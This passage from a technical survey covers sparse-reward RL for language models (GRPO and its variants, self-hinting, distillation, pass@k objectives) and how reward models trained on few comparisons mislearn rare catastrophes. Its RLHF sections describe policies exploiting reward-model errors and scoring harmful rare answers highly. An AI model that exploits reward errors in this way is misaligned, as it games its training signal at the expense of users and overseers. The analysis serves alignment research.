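The search methods go from best to worst because the adjustment had concealed that they often find no suitable input and return zero. Parulekar and Liu also fixed an error in the recombination code, which accounts for some of the change. The exact losses of the search methods mean little because they depend heavily on $\varepsilon$.

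Of the two activation methods, the climb is closer to the truth on average, but recombination is the better choice when underestimates are more harmful, because it usually overestimates. A developer deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough might reasonably prefer the overestimate. The climb also takes 300 to 400 times as long as recombination.

The evidence is weakest for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the estimate used as the true value has a relative error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest instances, the climb no longer beat recombination on every model under the symmetric loss. All three models were also tiny, with one to four layers, and their inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, unlike real prompts.

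## Learning a policy from rare successes

Most of the methods so far estimate the value or failure rate of a fixed policy. Training uses each estimate to update the policy, so a noisy estimate moves it in a partly random direction. A typical case is a language model learning to solve hard maths problems through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. On the hardest problems nearly every attempt gets 0, so the rare outcome is a correct answer, which the designer wants to make more common.

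### The gradient of a success rate

Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $R(y)$ be the reward of 1 or 0. The success rate on this prompt is $p = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(y)$. Training moves $\theta$ in the direction that raises $p$ fastest, which is the gradient $\nabla p$. Since $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \ln \pi_\theta$, the gradient is an average over the model's own responses:

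$$\nabla p = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,S(y)\big], \qquad S(y) = \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The push towards a response $y$, written $S(y)$, is the direction in which a small change to the parameters makes $y$ more probable. The policy-gradient estimate is the average of $R_i S_i$ over $n$ sampled responses, where $R_i$ is the reward for response $i$ and $S_i$ is the push towards it. This direct average is unbiased, and failures contribute nothing to it because their reward is zero.

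Let $\mu_1$ be the average push over successful responses and $\sigma_1^2$ the mean squared distance of those pushes from $\mu_1$. Then $\nabla p = p\mu_1$, and a single term $R_i S_i$ has variance $p(\sigma_1^2 + |\mu_1|^2) - p^2|\mu_1|^2$. Dividing by $n$ and by the squared length of the gradient gives the squared relative error:

$$\frac{1-p}{np} + \frac{\sigma_1^2}{np\,|\mu_1|^2}$$

The first term is the squared relative error of the direct average for a rare outcome. With 16 responses and a success rate of 1%, this term alone makes the relative error about 250%. The second term adds further error because two correct proofs may have little wording in common, and the estimate pushes the model towards the incidental wording of each as well as towards whatever made them correct. Only more successes can average out the effect of the incidental wording.

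Failures contain very little information about how to succeed. Because the probabilities of all responses sum to 1, the pushes average to zero over all responses, so the average push over failures is

$$\mu_0 = -\frac{p}{1-p}\,\mu_1$$

When 1% of attempts succeed, a step away from a failed attempt improves the policy on average 1/99 as much as a step towards a successful one. For the same reason, subtracting a constant baseline from every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged. A baseline removes a lot of noise when most attempts succeed but little when successes are rare, because the noise then comes from the few successes.

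### Scoring each response against its group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, gets its baseline from the model's other responses to the same prompt. It samples a group of $G$ responses and gives each an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{s}$$

where $\bar R$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. It multiplies the push towards each response by that response's advantage, applying the same number to every token. (It also limits how far a single update can move the model's probabilities.)

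*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026) derives the advantages for a reward of 1 or 0. If $k$ of the $G$ responses succeed, each success gets $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each failure gets $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. If all the responses fail or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. The table shows the possible outcomes for 16 responses and a success rate of 1%.

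| Successes in the group | Chance | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.1% | – | 0 |
| 1 | 13.8% | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 1.0% | 2.65 | −0.38 |

(Some versions divide by $G-1$ when computing the standard deviation, which makes the lone success worth 3.75 and each failure −0.25.)

About 93% of the groups that give any signal therefore depend on a single success. Li and colleagues also derive how noisy the update is. With $\sigma_0^2$ for the spread of the pushes among failures, the squared signal-to-noise ratio of a group with $k$ successes is

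$$\text{SNR}^2(k) = \frac{|\mu_1 - \mu_0|^2}{\sigma_1^2/k + \sigma_0^2/(G-k)}$$

They conclude that the ratio rises with the number of successes, which holds if the failure term stays fixed. But in a group of fixed size, each extra success means one fewer failure. If the pushes from successes and failures vary equally, the ratio is highest when half of the responses succeed. For 16 responses, $\text{SNR}^2$ with one success is a bit under a quarter of that peak, so a lone success still gives a usable, if noisy, update. More is lost because only about one group in seven has any successes.

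As a side effect, dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO give hard prompts roughly double the relative weight that maximising the average success rate would. The group estimate would otherwise be unbiased apart from a constant factor of 15/16. With the division, the average update is about 3.7 times the true gradient for a prompt with a 1% success rate and 1.9 times for one with a 50% success rate.

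### How many groups give no signal

In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B, a model with one billion parameters, on 200 short programming tasks from the MBPP benchmark. Over the whole run, 83% of responses earned no reward. In 74% of groups, every response earned the same reward, so those groups gave no signal. Training made almost no progress for about the first 600 steps.

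If every response in the run had had the same 17% chance of success, about 47% of groups of four, the size used in their worked example, would have had identical rewards. The measured share was 74%, which suggests that successes clustered in certain tasks or in the later part of training. An average success rate can therefore make a training set look more useful than it is.

Some prompts never give any signal during training. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 15,000 maths problems. During a GRPO run, Llama-3.2-3B attempted each problem roughly 34 times and failed every attempt on 40% of them. For Qwen3-4B, a stronger model, the share was 1.3%.

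The obvious remedy is to sample more responses per prompt. At a success rate of 1%, a group needs 69 responses for an even chance of at least one success, and at one in 10,000 it needs about 6,900. Another common remedy is to discard the groups without a signal and draw new prompts until the batch is full. This keeps the updates informative, but at a 1% success rate it discards about six of every seven groups. Liao and colleagues also point out that it shifts training towards easier prompts. The methods below are designed to learn more from the same number of attempts.

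### Remembering earlier attempts

Kim and colleagues keep GRPO's sampling and change only the estimate of the success rate. Their method, discounted Beta-Bernoulli estimation, treats each prompt's earlier results as pseudo-counts. A prompt starts with $\alpha = \beta = 1$, and after $N$ responses with $K$ successes the counts become

$$\alpha \leftarrow \lambda\alpha + K, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \lambda\beta + N - K$$

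The discount factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, gives older results less weight because the model that produced them has since changed. The estimated success rate is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Each success has an advantage of $\sqrt{\beta/\alpha}$ and each failure has an advantage of $-\sqrt{\alpha/\beta}$, so the advantage is never zero.

With groups of 16 and $\lambda = 0.5$, if every response to a prompt fails on the first four passes through the data, each response gets an advantage of −0.17 on the first pass, −0.10 on the second, −0.07 on the third and −0.05 on the fourth. If one response then succeeds on the fifth pass, its advantage is about 5.4, compared with 3.9 under GRPO, because the earlier failures lower the estimated success rate.

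The discounted estimate is biased towards the past, so Kim and colleagues tested whether it was still more accurate than the group average. During a GRPO run, they drew 128 extra responses to a sample of prompts and used their average reward as the reference. The discounted estimate had a lower mean squared error than the group average for most discount factors, and its error was lowest at a factor of 0.4. With that factor, it was more accurate than the group average for groups of up to 16 responses.

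They then trained two models on about 17,000 maths problems, using groups of eight responses. Across six maths benchmarks, the method's average accuracy was 30.0% with the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 51.3% with the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 26.6% and 49.0% for GRPO. The gains were larger on three tests of general reasoning, at 10.1 and 8.3 percentage points respectively. The method uses no extra responses or memory.

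These results probably overstate the method's benefit slightly, because Kim and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by comparing accuracy on the same maths benchmarks. For the larger model, every setting they tried beat GRPO, but for the smaller one, $\lambda = 1$ (no forgetting) did slightly worse than GRPO. The trained models also wrote longer, less varied answers, although their best answer out of eight was at least as good as under GRPO. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from hard problems, because the method also gives a positive advantage to groups in which every response succeeds. Kim and colleagues credit the gain to these groups and to those in which every response fails, without separating the two.

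### Giving failures less weight

Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2026), in *HPO*, observe that most responses in a sparse-reward run have negative advantages, and they worry that the many failures outweigh the few successes. Their method, hysteretic policy optimization, multiplies every negative advantage by a weight between 0 and 1. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, and it divides by the average length of all responses. GRPO divides by each response's own length instead, so longer wrong answers get a smaller penalty per token.

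They tested the weight on TeleLogs, a task that involves finding the cause of a fault in a 5G network. The model they used, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had already been trained on worked examples.

| Weight on failures | Final reward | Average response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (successes only) | 0.71 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 225 |
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 471 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 653 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 715 |
| 1 (equal weight) | 0.72 | 696 |
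| Adaptive | 0.84 | 686 |
| GRPO | 0.73 | 729 |

When failures had no weight in training, the model stopped reasoning and guessed in about 16 tokens. This is the clearest side effect of training on successes alone, and a good reason not to do it. The adaptive version sets the weight on failures to the ratio of positive to negative advantages in the batch, with a minimum of 0.4.

Sana and colleagues' explanation is less convincing than their results. Advantages within a group sum to zero. In a group of 16 with one success, the success has a positive advantage 15 times the size of each failure's negative one, so it already balances the 15 failures before any reweighting. Giving failures less weight tilts the update towards successes, which may well help, but it doesn't correct an imbalance of the kind they describe.

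The adaptive rule also can't adapt when successes are very rare. The weight stays at its minimum of 0.4 until about a quarter of responses succeed. With one success in eight responses, for example, the ratio of successes to failures is 1/7, well below that minimum. On TeleLogs, a fixed weight of 0.4 reached only 0.76.

Results on Countdown, a puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target, are consistent with this doubt. On the four-number version with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the adaptive method scored 0.54 and GRPO 0.40 after 200 steps, but both scored 0.58 after 1,000. With the weakest model, which had the fewest successes, the adaptive method was slightly behind GRPO after 200 steps, at 0.17 compared with 0.19, and slightly ahead after 1,000. The method seems most useful when successes are uncommon but not very rare. In a group with no successes, every advantage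 is still zero, so weighting it has no effect.

### Making success likelier during training

A hint can turn a hopeless prompt into a useful one. The chance that a group has mixed results is

$$1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

which is highest at $p = 0.5$. With eight responses it is about 0.8% at a success rate of one in 1,000 and 94% at 30%. Liao and colleagues use this in SAGE, their self-hinting method. For each training problem they have a reference solution. The model first tries the problem unaided. If all the responses fail, the model reads the reference solution, writes a short plan from it, and tries again with the plan in the prompt. There are three levels of hint, each more detailed than the last. The reward stays the same, and at test time the model gets no hints.

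The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks and, in brackets, the share of training problems that the model never solved.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Self-hinting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.8% (56.9%) | 21.9% (40.2%) | 23.9% (30.0%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.8% (29.8%) | 41.1% (10.3%) | 42.3% (8.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.8% (21.8%) | 68.7% (1.3%) | 70.0% (1.0%) |

The gains over GRPO are modest and, as one would expect, largest for the model with the most unsolved problems. Self-hinting took 2.3 times as long as GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B. The comparison fixed the number of training steps, so GRPO might have achieved some of the same gain with more responses per problem. A faster version, which sets the hint level from the previous pass's success rate, took 1.2 times as long as GRPO and kept at least part of the gain on every model.

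The method also gives hints on problems that don't need them. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, eight attempts all fail about two thirds of the time, and each such failure triggers a hint. A more basic uncertainty is whether a skill learned with a hint carries over to the same problem without one, since the update raises the probability of a solution given the hint and nothing in the objective guarantees transfer. The evidence for transfer is that accuracy without hints improved and the model needed fewer hints as training went on. When Liao and colleagues tried the apparent shortcut of scoring hinted solutions as if the hint had been absent, accuracy on a harder training set fell from 59.2% to 56.5%.

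Li and colleagues use a related idea to train models to recover from mistakes in their own reasoning. They take a problem that the model solves reliably, replace a passage of a correct solution with a misleading one, and reward the model if it still reaches the right answer. At first the model almost never does, so they show it both the correct and the misleading passage, ask for a repair, and train it to produce that repair when it sees only the misleading version.

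With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, accuracy after such a corruption rose from 12.4% to 34.4% with rewards alone and to 95.6% with the repairs. Using repairs written by GPT-5, a much stronger model, raised it to only 52.7%. Li and colleagues explain this with a first-order calculation, which shows that the immediate gain from imitating a repair is roughly proportional to the probability the model already assigns it. Slightly raising the probability of a repair the model would almost never write has little effect on its results. The smaller model assigned GPT-5's repairs lower probability, and imitating them also did more damage to its answers to unrelated questions.

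### Letting a larger model find the successes

A stronger model succeeds more often on the same problems. In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) run GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter model and then transfer what it has learned to a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The small model first learns from the large one's solutions. It then writes its own, and the large model's probabilities provide a signal for every token instead of a single 1 or 0 at the end.

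| Training of the 1.7-billion-parameter model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO directly | 75.9% | 19.8% |
| Transfer from the 8-billion model before its GRPO training | 71.5% | 15.0% |
| Transfer from the 8-billion model after its GRPO training | 79.3% | 25.2% |

The middle row shows that size alone doesn't explain the gain, because the large model had to learn from the rewards first. The comparison holds the number of checked problems fixed but doesn't count the compute used to train the larger model. Afterwards, ordinary GRPO became more useful for the small model. In a separate run that saved half of the problems for GRPO, the small model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 75.4% to 78.5%.

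Singh and colleagues add a second model, a critic, that writes comments on the main model's first attempt before it tries again. The critic is rewarded when the second attempt succeeds. On MATH-500 the system scored 46.6%, compared with 39.6% with comments from a critic that never learned and 36.6% for GRPO alone. One drawback is that every answer at deployment takes two attempts and a comment.

### Aiming at the best of many attempts

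All the methods above still aim to raise the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If a user can run a program $k$ times and keep any answer that passes the check, a better goal is the chance of at least one success. Its gradient is

$$\nabla\big[1-(1-p)^k\big] = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p$$

For any one problem, this points in the same direction as before and changes only the weight. With $k = 16$, a problem with a 1% success rate has a weight of 13.8, while one with a 50% success rate has a weight of 0.0005. Problems that the model already solves half of the time therefore have almost no effect on training.

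A designer who doesn't know $k$ in advance can maximise $\ln p$ instead. Its gradient adds up the gradients for every $k$, each divided by $k$:

$$\nabla \ln p = \frac{\nabla p}{p} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} (1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p$$

The estimator averages the log-probability gradients of the successful responses, dividing by the number of successes instead of the number of responses, and is zero if there are no successes. In expectation, a group of $G$ responses gives exactly the first $G$ terms of the sum. With 16 responses, the weight is 14.9 for a problem the model solves 1% of the time and 2 for one it solves 50% of the time, so hard problems get much more weight than under GRPO.

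*The Tail and the Judge* (Ramasubramanian, 2026) extends this objective from pass-or-fail rewards to graded ones, such as how fast a program runs. The graded version concentrates the gradient on levels of quality that the policy rarely reaches. The thesis proves that this version matches best-of-many use, where only the best of several attempts is kept, for every number of attempts at once. It also reports that training with this version took maze policies from a near-zero success rate to solving most mazes optimally.

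None of this reduces the noise in the gradient for a hard problem. A lone success now determines the whole update for its problem. Because all problems share the model's parameters, large noisy updates could reduce single-attempt accuracy on easier problems, which would be a bad tradeoff for a chatbot that gives each user one answer.

### Older answers

Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, is one of the oldest remedies for rare success in reinforcement learning. It doesn't help methods that score whole responses, such as GRPO. With no discounting and a final potential of zero, every attempt at the same prompt gets the same total bonus, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group average. Shaping helps learners that update after each step, such as temporal-difference learners, because they can act on an early bonus before the rest of the episode cancels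 it. The token-by-token signal that Sang and colleagues use is similar, but unlike shaping, it changes the goal, because the small model learns to imitate the large one.

Relabelling, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017 as hindsight experience replay, works for policies that take a goal as an input. Suppose a robot has to set 20 switches to a particular pattern. A random attempt succeeds about once in a million tries, but every failed attempt shows how to reach some other pattern. The learner replaces the original goal with the pattern it reached, counts the episode as a success, and relies on generalisation from many such patterns to reach the original goal. Relabelling can mislead the learner when outcomes depend partly on chance, because a lucky outcome then looks like the result of the actions before it. It also requires failed attempts to achieve something worth learning,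 which an incorrect proof usually doesn't. Self-hinting instead keeps the goal and makes the starting point easier.

Exploration bonuses reward novelty. A common form adds $c/\sqrt{N(s)}$ to the reward for visiting a state $s$ that the learner has already visited $N(s)$ times, so the bonus shrinks as the state becomes familiar. In a maze, this eventually leads the learner to the exit. But a language model can produce an almost unlimited number of novel wrong answers, so the same bonus could keep rewarding them without bringing the model any closer to a correct one.

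Hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2019, deals with a different part of the noise. Let $h(a \mid s)$ be how often successful episodes take action $a$ in state $s$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{success} \mid s,a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)} = \frac{h(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

If an action is three times as common in successful episodes as it is under the policy overall, taking it triples the chance of success. An action that is equally common in both makes no difference and should get no credit.

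Suppose a task has 50 steps. Success depends on one step, where the system must choose an option that it picks 1% of the time, and the other 49 are coin flips that don't matter. Ten thousand attempts contain about 100 successes. The plain policy gradient gives all 50 choices in a successful episode the same credit, and its relative error is about 37%. A learner that knew $h$ exactly could replace the update towards each action taken with the average update over the actions that successful episodes take at that step. The coin flips would then contribute nothing, and the error would drop to about 10%. The plain estimate would need nearly 14 times as many successes to match that.

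This method can't remove the rest of the error, because that error comes from the number of successes. The learner also has to estimate $h$ from successful episodes. If it does so separately for each step from the same 100 successes, the calculation returns exactly the plain estimate, with the same noise. As with temporal-difference learning, the gain depends on pooling information from different places.

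### When no attempt has ever succeeded

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts on average, and training allows 80. There is a 99.9% chance that all 80 fail. Those failures also wouldn't show how hard the problem is, since 80 failures in a row would happen 45% of the time even at a success rate of 1%. The table shows what information each method can use.

| Method | Signal without a success | Where the signal comes from |
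|---|---|---|
| GRPO, with or without less weight on failures | None | – |
| Best-of-many objectives | None, unless the reward is graded | The grader |
| Hindsight credit assignment | None | – |
| Discounted Beta-Bernoulli estimation | Yes, but almost all of it is noise | One imaginary success per prompt |
| Self-hinting | Yes, if a hinted attempt succeeds | A reference solution |
| Imitating repairs | Yes | A correct solution from a clean start |
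| Transfer from a larger model | Yes | The larger model, if it can solve such problems |
| Written feedback | Only if a second attempt succeeds | What the critic already knows |
| Shaping | Yes, for learners that update at each step | The designer's potential |
| Relabelling | Yes | Other goals that failed attempts reached |
| Exploration bonuses | Yes, towards novelty | Counts of earlier visits |

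Discounted Beta-Bernoulli estimation is the most misleading entry, because it changes the model's parameters even when every response fails. Each failed response gets a negative advantage, so the update pushes the model away from that response. But at this success rate, the average push over failures is only about a hundred-thousandth the size of the push over successes. If success were impossible, the average would be exactly zero and the update would be noise. Updates from failures may still break a habit of repeating one wrong answer, but they cannot favour correct answers over other wrong ones.

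Liao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 4,500 problems that it had never solved during an earlier run, sampling 32 responses per problem at each step. Without hints, accuracy on the benchmarks improved slightly and then fell. They attribute the fall to overfitting on the few problems that the model began to solve. With hints that the model kept rewriting as it learned, accuracy rose steadily. The hints relied on information from reference solutions, so the method can't help with a problem that nobody has solved.

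Relabelling and exploration bonuses are natural candidates for a problem the learner has not yet solved, because neither needs a solution to learn from. They work best when the goal is slightly beyond what the learner can already reach, and when an automatic check can determine what each failed attempt achieved. A graded reward also helps without a full solution. If one program passes three of ten tests and another passes none, the difference in reward gives the learner a signal even though neither program is correct, as long as passing more tests is a step towards passing all of them.

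## What a reward model learns from few human labels of rare outcomes

Programs can grade maths answers, but medical advice and most of a chatbot's other work need a person's judgement. People can judge only a small share of the answers, so developers train a reward model, a network that uses those judgements to predict how good any answer is. The chatbot then learns from the reward model's scores. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If few of the judgements involve a catastrophe, the reward model may fail to detect one, or may detect it but give it far too small a penalty.

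### Fitting rewards to comparisons

Labellers usually see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, turns these choices into numbers. It assumes that answer $y$ beats answer $y'$ with a probability that depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A gap of 0 means a coin flip, a gap of 1 means the better answer wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 4.6 means it wins 99% of the time. Training looks for the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. With $y_i^+$ for the winner of comparison $i$ and $y_i^-$ for the loser, that means minimising the average loss

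$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \sigma\big(r(y_i^+) - r(y_i^-)\big)$$

The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. In older uses, such as taste tests and sports leagues, each competitor has its own score. A reward model instead computes the score from the text, so it can rate answers that nobody has compared.

### Ten comparisons in 10,000

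Suppose 10 of 10,000 comparisons pair a catastrophic answer with an ordinary one. A reward model that gets all 10 wrong and everything else right is 99.9% accurate.

The training loss is not much more sensitive. A model that gives catastrophic and ordinary answers the same reward has a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69, on each of those ten comparisons. Removing that loss would lower the average over all 10,000 comparisons by 0.0007. If labellers pick the better of two ordinary answers 75% of the time, the standard error of that average is about 0.005, seven times as large.

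A big network may well fit the ten comparisons anyway, because training pushes hardest on the pairs the network gets most wrong. But fitting ten known catastrophes is weak evidence that it will judge others correctly. A random test set of 1,000 comparisons has a 37% chance of containing no catastrophic ones. Even if the model gets ten new catastrophic comparisons right, its error rate on such comparisons could be as high as 26% (the exact 95% bound that the rule of three approximates). Counting each catastrophic comparison 100 times in the loss corrects for their low weight but adds no new kinds of catastrophe to the data.

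### Why a low average error doesn't ensure a good policy

A low average error might be good enough if the chatbot kept producing the same mix of answers that the labellers saw. Training changes the mix, though. Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025), in a summary of their paper *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, work out what follows. Their argument has four premises:

1. The developer trains the reward model until its average error is below some tolerance $\epsilon$, on behaviour drawn from a distribution $D$.
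2. If some kind of behaviour has a probability below $\epsilon$ under $D$, the model can give it the highest score of all and still meet the tolerance.
3. Some behaviour that is this rare under $D$ is harmful.
4. Optimisation favours whatever scores highest, whether or not it resembles $D$.

It follows that a reward model can pass its test and still produce a harmful policy.

The formal version measures error as $\mathbb{E}_D\big[|\hat R - R|\big]$ divided by the range of $R$, where $R$ is the true reward and $\hat R$ the learned one. A policy's regret is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. A distribution $D$ is safe if every $\hat R$ with an error of at most $\epsilon$ leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit $L$. The main negative result is that $D$ is unsafe whenever there is a policy with regret of at least $L$ whose states and actions have a total probability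 below $\epsilon$ under $D$. The proof uses an $\hat R$ that is slightly above the maximum true reward on those states and actions and equals $R$ everywhere else.

Fluri and colleagues give the example of a harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space. Labellers will hardly ever have seen one, so the reward model can score it highly with barely any effect on the average error. There are also many such styles. If at least $1/\epsilon$ bad policies have no states and actions in common, no distribution $D$ can cover them all, so every distribution is unsafe. With a tolerance of 1%, a hundred such policies are enough.

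There is a positive result too. If $D$ gives every state and action some probability, a small enough tolerance makes it safe, and it is sufficient that

$$\epsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt 2}\cdot\frac{\text{range}(J)}{\text{range}(R)}\cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a)\cdot L$$

where $J$ is the expected return of a policy and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The bound is tight to within a factor of $\sqrt 2$, and everything before the minimum comes to at most 0.71. If the least-covered action has a probability of one in a million and regret must stay below 10%, the tolerance has to be below about 0.00000007. No realistic test set could confirm an error that small.

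These are worst-case results. $D$ counts as unsafe if even one bad reward model would pass the test, however unlikely training is to produce it. Fluri and colleagues say that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and they leave open how much of the trouble with real chatbots their results explain. The argument is best read as a limit on what can be guaranteed from average error, since it doesn't give the probability that a given system will fail.

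### When a penalty for drifting helps

RLHF normally includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the chatbot as it was before this stage of training. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy has a standard form, which Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, take as their starting point:

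$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference policy gives a harmful style of answer once in a million times, and the reward model scores that style 5 points above everything else. With $\beta = 1$, training makes the style 148 times as common, which is still only about one answer in 7,000. With $\beta = 0.25$, the factor is $e^{20}$, and more than 99% of answers have the harmful style.

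The penalty therefore helps if the reference policy rarely misbehaves and the reward model's errors are small compared with $\beta$. The data can't establish the second condition, because if labellers compare pairs of answers from the reference policy, only about one pair in 500,000 will include the harmful style. The negative result carries over to RLHF because of this gap in the data. Fluri and colleagues prove that data from the reference policy are unsafe if every prompt has some answer that is bad enough and rare enough. How rare it must be depends on the strength of the penalty.

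When $D$ covers everything and the tolerance is small enough, regularisation guarantees a policy with less regret than the reference policy, unless the reference policy was already the best under the penalised true reward. The resulting policy may still be far from the best one.

Keeping a model closer to the reference is not always safer, either. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that language models trained more conservatively on fixed data later exploited reward errors more when adapted online. The conservatism came from an earlier training stage, so the finding doesn't contradict the formula above, but it undermines the assumption that caution at one stage carries over to the next.

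### A catastrophe that always loses has no measurable size

Now suppose the reward model recognises the catastrophe every time. The catastrophe has lost all $m$ of its comparisons with an ordinary outcome, and $\Delta$ is the gap between their rewards. The log-likelihood of those results and its slope are

$$\ell(\Delta) = -m\ln\big(1+e^{-\Delta}\big), \qquad \frac{d\ell}{d\Delta} = \frac{m}{1+e^{\Delta}} > 0$$

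The slope is always positive, so a larger gap always fits the comparisons better, and the best-fitting gap is infinite. With ten comparisons, the probability of the observed results is 93.5% if the gap is 5 and 99.95% if it is 10. If the gap is 1,001, as it is between the two outcomes of the risky option in earlier sections, the probability is 100% to hundreds of decimal places. The reward model can therefore learn from these comparisons that the catastrophe is worse, but almost nothing about how much worse.

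Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, cite a condition that Ford proved in 1957. The estimates are all finite only if the competitors cannot be split into two groups where one won every comparison with the other. If a catastrophe loses every comparison, it forms one group and everything else forms the other, so the estimates are not all finite.

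More comparisons raise the lower limit on the gap very slowly. If the catastrophe loses all $n$ comparisons, its chance of winning is at most $3/n$ by the rule of three, so the gap is at least about $\ln(n/3)$. This limit is 5.8 for 1,000 comparisons and 12.7 for a million.

In practice, training produces a finite number because something else stops the gap from growing. A common choice is to subtract $\lambda\Delta^2/2$ from the log-likelihood, which is equivalent to a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt\lambda$. The estimate is then the solution of

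$$\frac{m}{1+e^{\Delta}} = \lambda\Delta$$

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Estimated gap, 10 comparisons | Estimated gap, 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| 0.01 | 5.2 | 9.3 |
| 0.0001 | 9.3 | 13.5 |

This calculation does not use the true size of the catastrophe, so the table would be the same whether the true gap were 20 or 20,000. A hundredfold change in the penalty has the same effect as a hundredfold change in the data.

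The estimated gaps in the table are small enough to reverse a decision. Suppose a learner is given the true rate of catastrophe for the risky option, 1 in 1,000 episodes, and the option otherwise returns 1. The learner values this option at $1 - 0.001\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is its estimate of the gap, so it chooses the safe option, which returns 0.5, only if $\Delta$ is above 500. Every gap in the table is below 500, so the learner chooses the risky option.

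More elaborate regularisation has the same limitation. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) proves that its training objective always has a finite optimum, so scores cannot grow without bound. But when the comparisons are all one-sided, that optimum still depends on the prior.

### Mistakes by labellers are a poor measure of harm

If labellers sometimes choose the catastrophe by mistake, the estimated reward gap between it and the better answer is finite. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gives the best gap as the log-odds $\ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, where $\eta$ is the probability that a labeller chooses the better answer. If labellers make mistakes 1% of the time, the gap is 4.6 whether the catastrophe injures one person or a thousand, because the gap depends only on how often they make mistakes.

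Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, consider two answers, one with an obvious spelling error and one with dangerous medical advice. Each would lose nearly every comparison with a corrected version, so Bradley-Terry treats the two corrections as equally important. Whitfill and Slocum also prove that an algorithm that uses only comparisons cannot always choose the chatbot a developer prefers. If two chatbots differ on two prompts and each is better on one, two developers can agree on which answers are better and still prefer different chatbots, because they care about different prompts. Their comparison data would be identical, so the algorithm must choose wrongly for one of them.

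In theory, labellers' mistakes can reveal how much better one outcome is than another. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that unlimited comparisons contain more information when labellers err exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes than when they never err, because error-free choices reveal only the order of the outcomes. The result depends on that exact pattern of errors, and small departures from it matter most for rare catastrophes.

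*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) describes how sensitive a preference model's predictions are to small changes in strong preferences. Suppose an ordinary answer beats harmful answer A 99.9% of the time and harmful answer B 99.99% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model then predicts that A beats B 91% of the time. If the first figure were also 99.99%, the prediction would be 50%. A difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point, which would take thousands of comparisons to detect, therefore determines whether the model ranks A well above B or treats them as equal.

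### Asking about gambles and prices

A labeller's choice between gambles can reveal the size of a catastrophe. Let a good outcome be worth 1, a mediocre one 0.5 and the catastrophe $-L$. Offer a choice between the mediocre outcome for certain and a gamble that ends in catastrophe with probability $q$ and in the good outcome otherwise. Someone who maximises expected value is indifferent when

$$0.5 = (1-q) - qL, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L = \frac{0.5}{q} - 1$$

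If the labeller rejects the gamble at a risk of 1 in 1,000, $L$ is above 499, and if they accept it at 1 in 10,000, $L$ is below 4,999. These two answers narrow $L$ to within a factor of ten, which no number of plain comparisons could do. The small probability makes the catastrophe comparable with ordinary outcomes, so people accept some gambles and reject others, and the likelihood has a finite peak. The labeller only reads a description of the catastrophe, so nobody has to experience it.

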